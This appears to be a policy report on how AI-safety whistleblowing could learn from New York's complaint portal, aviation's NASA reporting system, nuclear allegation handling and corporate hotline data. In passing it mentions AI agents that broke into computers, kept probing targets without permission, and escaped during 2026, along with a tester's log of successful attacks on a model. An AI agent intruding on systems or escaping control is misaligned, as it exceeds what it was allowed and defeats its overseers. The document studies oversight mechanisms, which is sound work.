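In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James published an alert to the AI industry. It asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, describes the alert as a significant escalation and tells companies to expect more investigations.

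James invites reports about more than she has the power to act on. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will let her sue large developers that do not disclose their safety measures or promptly report incidents. Until then she has to rely on other laws, including New York's rules on protecting personal data and a federal law against hacking. She could use these if someone reported that an AI agent had broken into another company's computers. They would hardly help with the safety engineer's log, because the engineer's model has helped only in tests and nobody has attacked anything.

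After 1 January the engineer could report that the company had published a misleading account of its safety measures. James could investigate and sue, but like her counterpart in California, she would need a court order to force a change. The portal promises confidentiality, which is more than SB 53 requires in California, but Mondaq mentions no deadline for answering a complaint. The portal would help the contracted red-teamer most if she works in New York, where the state's general whistleblower law protects her.

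### What a percentage of a small fine is worth

None of these three channels offers a share of the fines for breaches of AI law. Adding one would do little in California. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so the maximum fine for one violation would produce no award under the SEC's formula. Without that threshold, the engineer would receive $100,000 to $300,000 of that fine, or about 9 to 28 weeks' income at the median pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for engineers at Anthropic. Her share of the $10,000 fine for retaliation would be at most $3,000.

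If she sees a 40% chance that reporting will cost her two years' pay at that rate, about $1.1 million, her expected loss is roughly $446,000. If she also thinks one such report in ten leads to an award, the award would have to be about $4.5 million to offset that loss. For an award of 30% of the money collected to reach that amount, the state would have to collect $14.9 million, or the maximum fine for 15 separate violations.

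European fines are large enough to fund substantial rewards for whistleblowers. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, and a 10% reward would be €60 million. A legislature could also raise the percentage, as Beri and Baker suggest for AI, but they say it must stay below 100% so that a company and an employee can't profit by staging a violation. They also advise introducing rewards gradually, since companies might cite a very generous scheme as a reason to resist audits.

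Even with larger fines, the most valuable warnings would go unpaid. If the engineer reports before the release and the company fixes the model, there may be no violation, and so no fine and no award. She would earn more by waiting until the company had released the model and broken its published framework. The SEC's penalty for delay is meant to discourage such waiting, but it cannot reward a warning that comes before any violation.

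A fixed payment for a confirmed danger would not depend on a fine. The office could pay the engineer once its own staff had repeated her tests and got the same result, even if the company had broken no law. The staff would need access to the model to repeat the tests. The European AI Office can demand that access, but the two state attorneys general might have to seek it in court.

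## Aviation and nuclear power: protected safety reporting

NASA does not pay for aviation safety reports, yet it receives about four times as many each year as the SEC receives tips. Most of NASA's reports come from people describing their own mistake or a hazard they encountered at work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives only a few hundred reports a year, but it can send an inspector to check them. People who want a reporting system for AI have borrowed ideas from both industries.

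### Why NASA holds the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

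The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the agency itself. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who admitted errors to it would have given it evidence against themselves. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976.

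NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that justifies the system's paperwork, gives the same reason for keeping employers out: people speak more freely to a body that can neither discipline nor prosecute them. But the filing projects 126,000 aviation reports that year, about 107,100 of them from airlines, which forward selected details from their own reporting programmes. Because the airlines receive those reports first, NASA's independence does not hide them from the employer.

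### How a report moves through the system

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He thought he had heard permission to enter a block of controlled airspace near a busy airport, but the controller had told him to stay out, and he clipped its corner. A report like his goes through these steps:

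1. **Filing.** Anyone may report, online or on paper. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators each have their own form. An identification strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. They are pilots and retired controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.
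3. **Callback.** An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything the report leaves uncertain.
4. **Removing identities.** NASA deletes the names and any other details that could identify the reporter or the people in the report. An airport, for example, becomes "ZZZ". NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, keeps no copy, and later destroys the original report.
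5. **Alerting.** If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends a version without identifying details to an organisation that can fix it. Urgent hazards go out as alert bulletins and lesser ones as "For Your Information" notices.
6. **Publishing.** About 7% of reports enter a public database, and a monthly newsletter retells some of them as lessons.

A report to NASA is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. While NASA still has the reporter's name, the analyst can ask questions without waiting for the reporter to check an anonymous mailbox. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody there can leak the name, but an analyst who notices a similar event a year later cannot call the reporter again. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

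By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026. Mechanics, whose work most resembles that of AI safety engineers, sent 260, or about 3%. The contract costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 per report.

Some alerts lead to quick corrections. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a 2023 notice about a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting to land. An FAA official found that two charts gave different directions for it and expected to have them corrected by 5 October. In another case, glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert was blinding pilots. NASA's alert about it also reached the state's energy commission, and the operator eventually repositioned the mirrors.

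But NASA can only pass on the information, not order corrections. These successes do not show how many alerts the recipients ignored. NASA acknowledges in its anniversary article that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### The waiver for mistakes reported within ten days

A pilot who reports his own mistake gets something in return. Even if the FAA finds that he broke a rule, it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

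- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that he was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The waiver matters only when the FAA learns about the mistake some other way, because the agency has promised not to ask NASA for the report or use it against him. The promise doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to submit reports about those, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names attached.

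Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 30% chance that the FAA will find out about his mistake and suspend him for 60 days. Filing a safety report saves him an expected 18 days of suspension, and the form takes about half an hour. If the chance of discovery were only 1%, filing would save him about half a day.

The waiver cannot be the only motive for reporting, since about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA. Protection and convenience still seem to matter. The Flight Safety Foundation found that air traffic controllers' share of NASA's reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after they got their own protected programme that forwarded copies to NASA.

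### What AIR21 adds

A waiver like the FAA's would not help the safety engineer with 14 successful attacks in her log, because she has made no mistake. She needs protection from her employer, which aviation workers get from a different law, the 2000 Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21).

AIR21 prohibits airlines and their contractors from retaliating against employees who report suspected violations of aviation safety rules to the employer or the federal government. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A dismissed worker has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took its rules on the burden of proof from AIR21.

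Suppose a mechanic reports that her supervisor signs off on inspections that nobody did. NASA may turn her report into a general lesson about paperwork, but its system cannot punish the supervisor or protect her job. To get the airline investigated, she has to go to the FAA, and if the airline then dismisses her, she has to file a complaint under AIR21. The confidential system works well for honest mistakes partly because it leaves deliberate wrongdoing to other channels. Reports about AI companies often allege that someone knew about a danger and released the product anyway, so a copy of NASA's system would leave out many of the most serious reports.

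### Boeing's internal channel

When Congress extended AIR21 in 2020, it also ordered an expert review of safety culture at companies that make airliners. The 24-member panel spent a year interviewing Boeing's staff and studying its procedures. Isidore and Wallace (2024) report in *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* that the panel found no "objective evidence" of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's claims.

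Boeing had reporting channels, but many employees did not know how to use them or whether it was safe to do so. Koenig (2024) writes that procedures and training kept changing, which confused people. The panel warned that this confusion might discourage reports, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. Employees also doubted that speaking up would change anything, Rosenblatt reports in *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

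The way Boeing investigated safety reports gave employees reason to fear retaliation. According to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*, the managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline were typically also in charge of these investigations, sometimes in their own chain of command. A manager could therefore investigate a complaint about himself while setting the pay of the employee who made it.

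The panel paid particular attention to a group of Boeing employees who check the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Like a safety engineer at an AI company, they look for faults in a product that their employer wants to sell. Boeing had reorganised the unit to shield them from pressure. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) quotes the panel's view that this helped but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. A manager could therefore punish an employee for a report without dismissing her, for example by changing her place in that ranking.

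The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. They included regular staff surveys and reporting channels independent of managers. The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the FAA's administrator cut the deadline to 90 days, according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that by September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 recommendations and was tracking each one.

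Boeing said that employees filed over 500% more reports through its Speak Up channel in early 2024 than a year before. A door plug had blown out of one of its aircraft in flight that January, which alone would have made people more alert to defects, so the increase may not reflect greater trust in the channel. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft, a power it had withdrawn after the crashes. This shows that the FAA had more confidence in Boeing's production, but not that employees now feel safe to report. Finding that out would take something like the panel's proposed surveys.

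### How the NRC handles an allegation

A technician at a nuclear plant notices that the record of a backup pump's monthly test carries a signature, although nobody ran the test. She can tell her supervisor, the plant's employee concerns programme or the NRC. The NRC calls such a report an allegation and handles it in stages:

1. **Receipt.** She can tell any NRC employee, including the inspectors stationed at the plant. The agency aims to send her a letter within 30 days that sets out her concerns as it understands them, so that she can correct mistakes.
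2. **Review board.** A board of NRC managers and specialists normally meets within 30 days of the report, or sooner if the danger is urgent, and decides how to check each concern.
3. **Checking.** The NRC may inspect the pump and its records itself, open an investigation if someone seems to have falsified them deliberately, or refer the concern to the plant's operator and review the operator's answer.
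4. **Closure.** A final letter tells her what the NRC found on each concern and why.

The NRC aims to finish most technical cases within about six months. Allegations of deliberate wrongdoing often take longer.

Referring the technician's concern to the operator saves the agency time, but it means the company she chose to bypass will handle it. The NRC withholds her name, but the details of her report could still identify her. The board is therefore supposed to consider whether a referral would expose her and whether the managers who would investigate are the ones she has accused.

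The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. It also publishes monthly figures for each reactor site on how many allegations it received, how many alleged retaliation, how many remain open and how many it substantiated. *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows 21 allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2024, compared with four in 2023 and three in 2025. Outsiders can use these counts to decide which sites to look into, though the counts alone don't explain what happened there. In June 2026 the NRC was still evaluating 81 allegations about operating reactors that it had received since January 2022, according to its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

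### 10 CFR 50.7 and employee concerns programmes

The NRC's rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7, covers plant operators, companies that have applied for a licence, and their contractors. These employers may not punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation to them or the NRC, for refusing to do something unlawful, or for testifying. They also may not use a contract to stop an employee from going to the NRC.

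Retaliation against a nuclear plant worker can lead to two separate cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence, but it cannot give a fired technician her job back. To get it back, she must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. A plant owner who retaliates risks much more than the $10,000 fine that an AI company faces under California's whistleblower law, because the owner cannot run the reactor without a licence.

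Most plants also run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the chain of command that takes reports from staff who don't want to go to their supervisor. The NRC encourages these programmes but does not require them. The plant's owner pays for the office, so its independence depends on whom it reports to and whether senior managers listen.

### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, discovered that workers refuelling a reactor at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut moved all of the hot fuel into a storage pool, although the plant's safety documents assumed that they would normally move only a third. They also moved it much sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed. If the pool's cooling had failed, the water might have boiled.

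Galatis raised the problem internally for more than a year before the company told the NRC. He concluded that neither would stop the practice, and in August 1995 he and an outside group formally petitioned the agency to act. NRC staff had known for years how the plant moved its fuel. *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors had shut down.

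In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to fix how it handled employees' concerns and to pay for an independent group to monitor the changes. It kept the reactors shut until it was satisfied with those changes and with the reactors' technical condition. These measures have no parallel in AI regulation. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, while the owner permanently closed the oldest.

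Millstone shows that a regulator with strong powers can't be relied on to use them. The NRC had a licence to enforce and inspectors on the site, but it let the practice continue until an engineer and then the press made it hard to ignore. Once it acted, it could make a working reporting channel a condition of operating. A California official who found the same faults at an AI company would have to ask a court to impose that requirement.

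### What would carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds researchers fairly optimistic that domestic AI rules can build on those for nuclear power and aviation. Some features would be easy to copy, such as screening by people who know the technology, a letter that answers each concern, and published figures for each site, but others depend on things that AI regulators mostly lack.

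| Feature | What it depends on | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver for prompt reports | A regulator that can punish the reporter and may learn of the mistake anyway | AI engineers need no licence, and most penalties fall on companies |
| Removing identities | Many similar workplaces and events | A handful of companies build the most powerful models |
| Independent checks | Inspectors with access and technical skill | The European AI Office can demand access; American states may need a court |
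| A clear finding | Agreed technical standards | Developers largely set their own limits |
| Alerts about patterns | Many comparable incidents | Few reports, about models that soon change |

The lack of standards would be an immediate problem, because the safety engineer has no agreed limit to compare the 7% success rate with, while the technician can point to a rule that requires a monthly pump test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes the general point that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, and that AI changes too quickly for audits before release to have a fixed target.

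Incident reports have the same problem. Existing frameworks collect different technical details because experts have not agreed on what the reports are for, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says there is also no agreed way to compare the data over time. NASA can compare a hundred reports about one confusing runway. An analyst with three reports about three AI models, two of which have since been replaced, would struggle to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

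Removing names would also protect people less in AI than in aviation. A pilot who misreads a sign at airport ZZZ could be any of thousands. If the published version of the engineer's report mentioned a test on water-plant software, her company would recognise the case, and her manager could again narrow the source to the 40 people on his list. An AI reporting system would have to wait and publish several similar cases together, which would delay the lesson, or publish much vaguer ones.

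Aviation's separation of roles should be easier to transfer to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU's rules on AI incidents should separate reporting from liability and give investigations to an independent authority. The paper warns that when one body has several roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. In the United States, the FAA regulates, NASA collects reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. A single AI office that asked people to report their own mistakes and also issued fines might soon receive as few reports as the FAA did in 1975.

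### Proposals for an AI version

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a voluntary federal hub modelled on systems like NASA's. Reporters could give their names only to the hub's staff, and a law would guarantee confidentiality. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published a similar plan. Such a hub would let a contracted red-teamer who works for several developers report a weakness they share without going through any of them. It would not protect her if one of them guessed who she was and stopped hiring her.

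The most developed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, published a draft for comment in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report some near misses. A member would warn the affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

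SAFE's founders cite NASA's reporting system as their model but describe it loosely. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way of responding to flight accidents, but that system excludes accidents. An Nvidia executive compared an AI agent's logs to a flight recorder. Flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, while NASA's analysts work from what people write and say. SAFE would therefore combine a confidential reporting system with an accident investigation. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be a central case for SAFE, whereas NASA would forward a report of a similar crime to the authorities with the names on it.

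The larger difference is that SAFE puts the duty to report on organisations. The safety engineer would depend on her company to file, and its managers might decide that 14 successes in a test were not a near miss. If they did file, SAFE would give the company no formal legal protection. The founders expect the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information to be enough without it.

Accascina supports the idea but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because the companies would run it and governments would only observe. He also worries that the lessons would stay among members. He would keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that the company involved could not decide alone.

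A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied to him with a harder objection. Pilots report partly because they get limited immunity, and Flores doubts that legislators would offer it to AI companies after a summer in which AI agents escaped. He also notes that controllers can see an aircraft stray even if nobody reports it, while the public knew nothing of the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. A company that expects nobody to find out is like the pilot with a 1% chance of discovery: immunity is worth little to it, and it could lose customers by reporting.

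*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory instead. An AI provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. The agency could then investigate and require every relevant provider to strengthen its security. Unlike NASA, the agency would have the power to order corrections. But the proposal doesn't answer Flores's objection about visibility, because a company can still hide an incident that the law requires it to report.

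The NRC can catch some concealment because it inspects each of the country's 95 operating reactors for thousands of hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An AI agency without inspectors would depend on employees to tell it what their companies had not disclosed. Those employees would need a direct, confidential way to report to the agency and a rule like 10 CFR 50.7 to protect them when they did.

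## Do internal reports lead to corrective action? Evidence from companies at large

Most AI developers publish no figures like the US nuclear regulator's, so evidence on whether internal channels work comes mainly from firms that sell hotlines and from academics who have analysed those firms' records or tested hotlines.

### Six measures

The largest collection of figures is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX and the academic studies rely on six measures:

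- reports per 100 employees, which ideally counts every report by any route, including conversations with a manager;
- the anonymous share, or the percentage of reports without a name;
- the substantiation rate, from which NAVEX leaves out cases that closed for lack of information;
- days to close, counted from the day the report arrives;
- the outcome of a substantiated report, such as discipline, dismissal, training, a change of policy or no action;
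- lawsuits and fines against the company in later years.

Only the outcome of a case directly measures corrective action, because a company can close a case without correcting anything. In 2025, companies closed 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the subject, on the day they arrived. NAVEX warns that many of these cases had only moved to another department.

The company also supplies most of the data. Its own investigator, or one it pays, usually decides whether a report is correct, so a high substantiation rate may reflect accurate reports, good investigators or a low standard of proof. Lawsuits and fines are harder for a company to manipulate, but they depend on many things besides its hotline.

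### Why more reports can be good news

Suppose one company has 100 problems a year and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 40 and its staff report half. The second company receives 20 reports and the first only 10, although the first has more than twice as many problems. Managers at the first company remain unaware of 90 problems, compared with 20 at the second.

Record-keeping affects the count too. The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record high. The median was 2.36 for organisations that logged reports from every source and 1.06 for those that logged only reports from their hotline and web form. A company could therefore double its apparent number of reports by also logging what people already tell their managers.

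Many executives nevertheless treat a low number of reports as a success. Stubben and Welch (2018) write in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that many leadership teams told compliance officers they aimed for no reports at all. But a company can have no reports because it hasn't told its staff about the hotline.

### Stubben and Welch on reports and lawsuits

Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether companies that use their internal reporting systems more actively face more lawsuits and settlements later. NAVEX gave them access to more than 1.2 million hotline records from over 900 U.S. public companies, without names or the text of the reports. They measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in each one, and how often managers opened and reviewed the reports.

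More active companies had fewer lawsuits. The figures are for an increase of one standard deviation in activity, roughly the difference between an average company and one more active than five out of six others.

| Period after the activity | Material lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

If an average company paid $10 million in settlements over three years, a similar but more active one would have paid about $8 million. Stubben and Welch found no link between the number of internal reports and the number of reports to regulators or other outsiders. They contrast this with earlier research by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, in which external whistleblowing was followed by more lawsuits and worse performance.

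The companies with the most reports had fewer lawsuits, even though serious problems tend to increase both. This is strong evidence against treating many reports as a sign of a bad company. If reports mainly reflected wrongdoing, those companies should also have had the most lawsuits.

It is less certain that the reports caused the drop in lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and treat its customers fairly, and so would have had fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The professors' summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reports that companies that used their internal reporting systems more tended to be older and more profitable. Companies used them less if their managers were better shielded from shareholders or their accounts showed signs of manipulation. Researchers can adjust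 for these differences, but not for traits they can't measure, such as a chief executive's private attitude to criticism.

The measure of activity also combines what employees do with what managers do. If the benefit comes from managers who read reports carefully, a company that only collected more reports would gain little. All the companies were NAVEX customers, so the study compares active hotlines with less active ones and cannot show what happens at a company with no hotline.

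Later versions of the study used more data. *Whistleblower Hotlines* (Pelletier, 2019) describes an analysis of nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies. According to the anti-corruption centre U4, the version published in 2020 linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The larger sample makes a coincidence less likely, but it does not show that internal reporting caused the difference.

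Fewer lawsuits may not mean that the company corrected anything. It may have paid the person who complained to stay quiet, or used the early warning to prepare its defence.

### Soltes's test of 250 hotlines

For *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted company hotlines himself. He drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized American ones. Over two months, he sent them four questions about possible misconduct, in random order, through web forms or by email. The questions concerned a favour to a local politician, a delay in processing invoices, harassment and discrimination. About two weeks after each message, he checked for a reply, ignoring automatic ones.

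One in five companies had at least one fault in its phone line, website or email address that made reporting harder. Some phone lines were disconnected and some web links were broken. At one company, the employee who answered told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring him back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another accepted anonymous emails only from staff accounts, which identify the sender. Soltes considers one in five a low estimate, because 19 companies kept their contact details on internal networks, where he could not test them.

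More than 90% of the companies with working hotlines answered in time. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version, puts the share that did not at about 10%. Companies answered questions about harassment and discrimination as readily as questions about money, which is good evidence against the claim that hotlines exist only to protect companies from lawsuits.

Even when a company replies, the reply may not be a good one. One message concerned a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school and might later vote on planning decisions that affected the company. Most companies asked for more details, but 46 gave a definite answer without them. Of those 46, which all had the same facts, slightly more than half approved the favour and the rest refused. Replies to the question about invoices had about an 18% chance of calling the matter serious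 when a named person signed them, compared with 4% when unsigned. People may take more care over replies they have to sign, though companies that let staff sign may also differ in other ways.

Soltes also read the companies' codes of conduct and found that 33 (13%) discouraged anonymous reports. The chance that a company did so rose from 10% with one recent regulatory violation to 17% with three.

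The test measures access to reporting channels and companies' replies, but doesn't cover investigations. The researcher's university lawyers worried that false allegations could amount to fraud, so he asked for advice about things that might happen. He also never answered the companies' follow-up questions. A real allegation against a senior manager might get a much slower reply.

Soltes cites a manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had concerned a single scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. A proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Testing only whether someone answered the hotline would not have revealed this problem.

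Regulators could repeat the experiment cheaply, and Soltes suggests that the FBI do so before prosecutors give a company credit for its hotline. At an AI developer, a tester could ask whether a release should be delayed if 14 of 200 attempted attacks succeeded, and check whether anyone who understands the question replies.

### Anonymous and named reports in NAVEX's data

In the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports in 2025 were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, reports 56% for its own customers. But NAVEX's figures for individual subjects imply that only about 28% of all reports in its data were anonymous. Large organisations tend to have lower anonymous shares, and they affect the overall share more than the median.

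The median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. The difference has hardly changed in three years. Anonymous reports also took slightly longer to close.

Part of the difference comes from what people report. Employees seldom hide their names when they report a lost customer file, and companies usually confirm such reports. They hide their names more often when they complain about discrimination, which is harder to prove. The size of this effect can be estimated because NAVEX publishes the anonymous share and the substantiation rate for each of 24 subjects. If anonymity made no difference to reports on the same subject, the mix of subjects alone would give named reports a substantiation rate of about 54% and anonymous ones about 49%. NAVEX found a gap of 16 points, not 5, so the subject probably explains only part of it. The comparison is rough because the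 16 points come from medians and the 5 from totals.

Substantiation rates also differ by reporting route. Web reports are anonymous more often than telephone reports (71% against 50%), yet organisations substantiate more of them (39% against 33%). If anonymity were the main obstacle to substantiation, web reports should have the lower rate. Reports by other routes, mostly in person, are almost never anonymous, and organisations substantiate 60% of them. Managers who hear complaints in person may record only those they already find convincing, which would inflate the rate for named reports.

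Some of the remaining gap may arise because anonymous reporters often don't follow up. In the median organisation, they returned to the system in only 31% of cases, up from 26% the year before, so investigators never heard from most of them again. A company might raise the figure by telling reporters when to check for a message.

NAVEX's data cover only organisations that chose to pay for its reporting system and received at least ten reports in the year, so companies whose staff are afraid to report are likely to be missing. North America accounted for 82% of the reports. Because NAVEX sells hotlines, it also has a commercial reason to present anonymous reports as useful, though its own figures show that companies confirm them less often than named ones.

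### What becomes of 100 anonymous reports

NAVEX does not publish outcomes separately for anonymous and named reports. The table below assumes that companies act in the same way on both kinds of report once they have found them correct.

| | Of 100 anonymous reports | Of 100 named reports |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | 34 | 50 |
| Led to some action | 29 | 43 |
| Led to a review or change of policy | 2 | 4 |

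These figures are probably too high because they treat every report as an allegation that reached a finding. About 8% of all reports are questions, and NAVEX does not say how many cases closed for lack of information. If 8 of the 100 anonymous reports were questions and another 20 were too vague to decide, the company would substantiate about 24, act on 21 and change a policy because of one or two.

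The assumption of equal treatment may also be wrong. A company might act less often on an anonymous report because nobody is waiting for an answer, or more often because it fears the reporter will go to the press.

Even so, anonymous reports lead to action fairly often. CFO magazine describes an older study of nearly 200,000 reports of all kinds, which found that 46% led to some action. NAVEX's figures imply about 38% for all reports. A hotline provider helped write the older study too.

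Most corrective action affects individuals. About a third of substantiated reports lead to discipline, and fewer than a fifth to someone leaving the company. Policy changes have become rarer every year since 2022 and now follow about 7% of substantiated reports. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees took no action on 36% of their substantiated reports, compared with 10% to 20% in larger ones.

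Weak responses to reports can also do harm. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice, according to the paper. The paper warns that a reporting system can make a company appear to follow the rules when misconduct is common. An employee who sees her report confirmed and then ignored also has little reason to send another.

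### Fear of retaliation and the reports nobody makes

These figures cover only people who reported. To measure how much fear deters others from reporting, researchers need something that changes what people stand to lose from retaliation without changing the amount of wrongdoing.

Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, study the question using unemployment insurance and workplace safety inspections. Unemployment benefits reduce what an employee loses if her employer fires her. Suppose she earns $1,000 a week, would need 20 weeks to find a new job, and sees a 20% chance that she will be fired for reporting. Her expected loss is $4,000 without benefits and $2,000 with benefits of $500 a week. If fear of dismissal keeps people from reporting, more generous benefits should lead to more complaints about unsafe workplaces.

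*The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites that study and a later one to support the view that employees hold back from reporting because they fear retaliation and doubt that regulators will investigate. It adds that many employees do not know that regulators have whistleblowing programmes. Better protection would not help those employees unless someone also told them where to report.

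Unemployment benefits would hardly affect a well-paid AI researcher's decision. At the median pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers, benefits of $500 a week would replace less than 5% of her income and none of her unvested shares.

It is hard to establish how many reporters suffer retaliation. Complaints of retaliation made up 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's data, while at least 57% of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it. The first figure underestimates retaliation, because people punished for one report may not trust the company with another. The second is probably too high, because it comes only from famous cases.

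Companies confirmed only 16% of the retaliation complaints in NAVEX's data, the lowest rate for any type of complaint. Some employees may mistake an ordinary decision for retaliation. But a company that confirms such a complaint creates evidence for a lawsuit against itself, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company investigate.

Whistleblowers who lack support from others appear to face more retaliation. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* used data from military and civilian employees of a large US base, and this link held for both sexes. Women reported more retaliation than men, and for men retaliation was also linked to having little power. A junior tester whose colleagues all want the release to go ahead would have little support and little power.

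### What this can predict about technical dangers

Nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, such as rudeness, harassment and pay. Reports about product quality and safety make up less than 1%. The table compares some of the subjects. Days to close are medians, and all other columns are totals.

| Subject | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated | Days to close |
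|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude or abusive behaviour | 7.9% | 43% | 48% | 31 |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% | 35 |
| Health and safety at work | 6.6% | 30% | 64% | 23 |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 18% | 69% | 36 |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 7% | 83% | 16 |

Companies confirm reports of physical danger more often than reports about behaviour, probably because physical evidence is easier to check. This is encouraging for a safety engineer who has a test log to support her report. A second-hand report, such as one from a product engineer who saw the log on a colleague's screen, may also be worth hearing. Welch writes in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that second-hand reports are more credible than people used to think.

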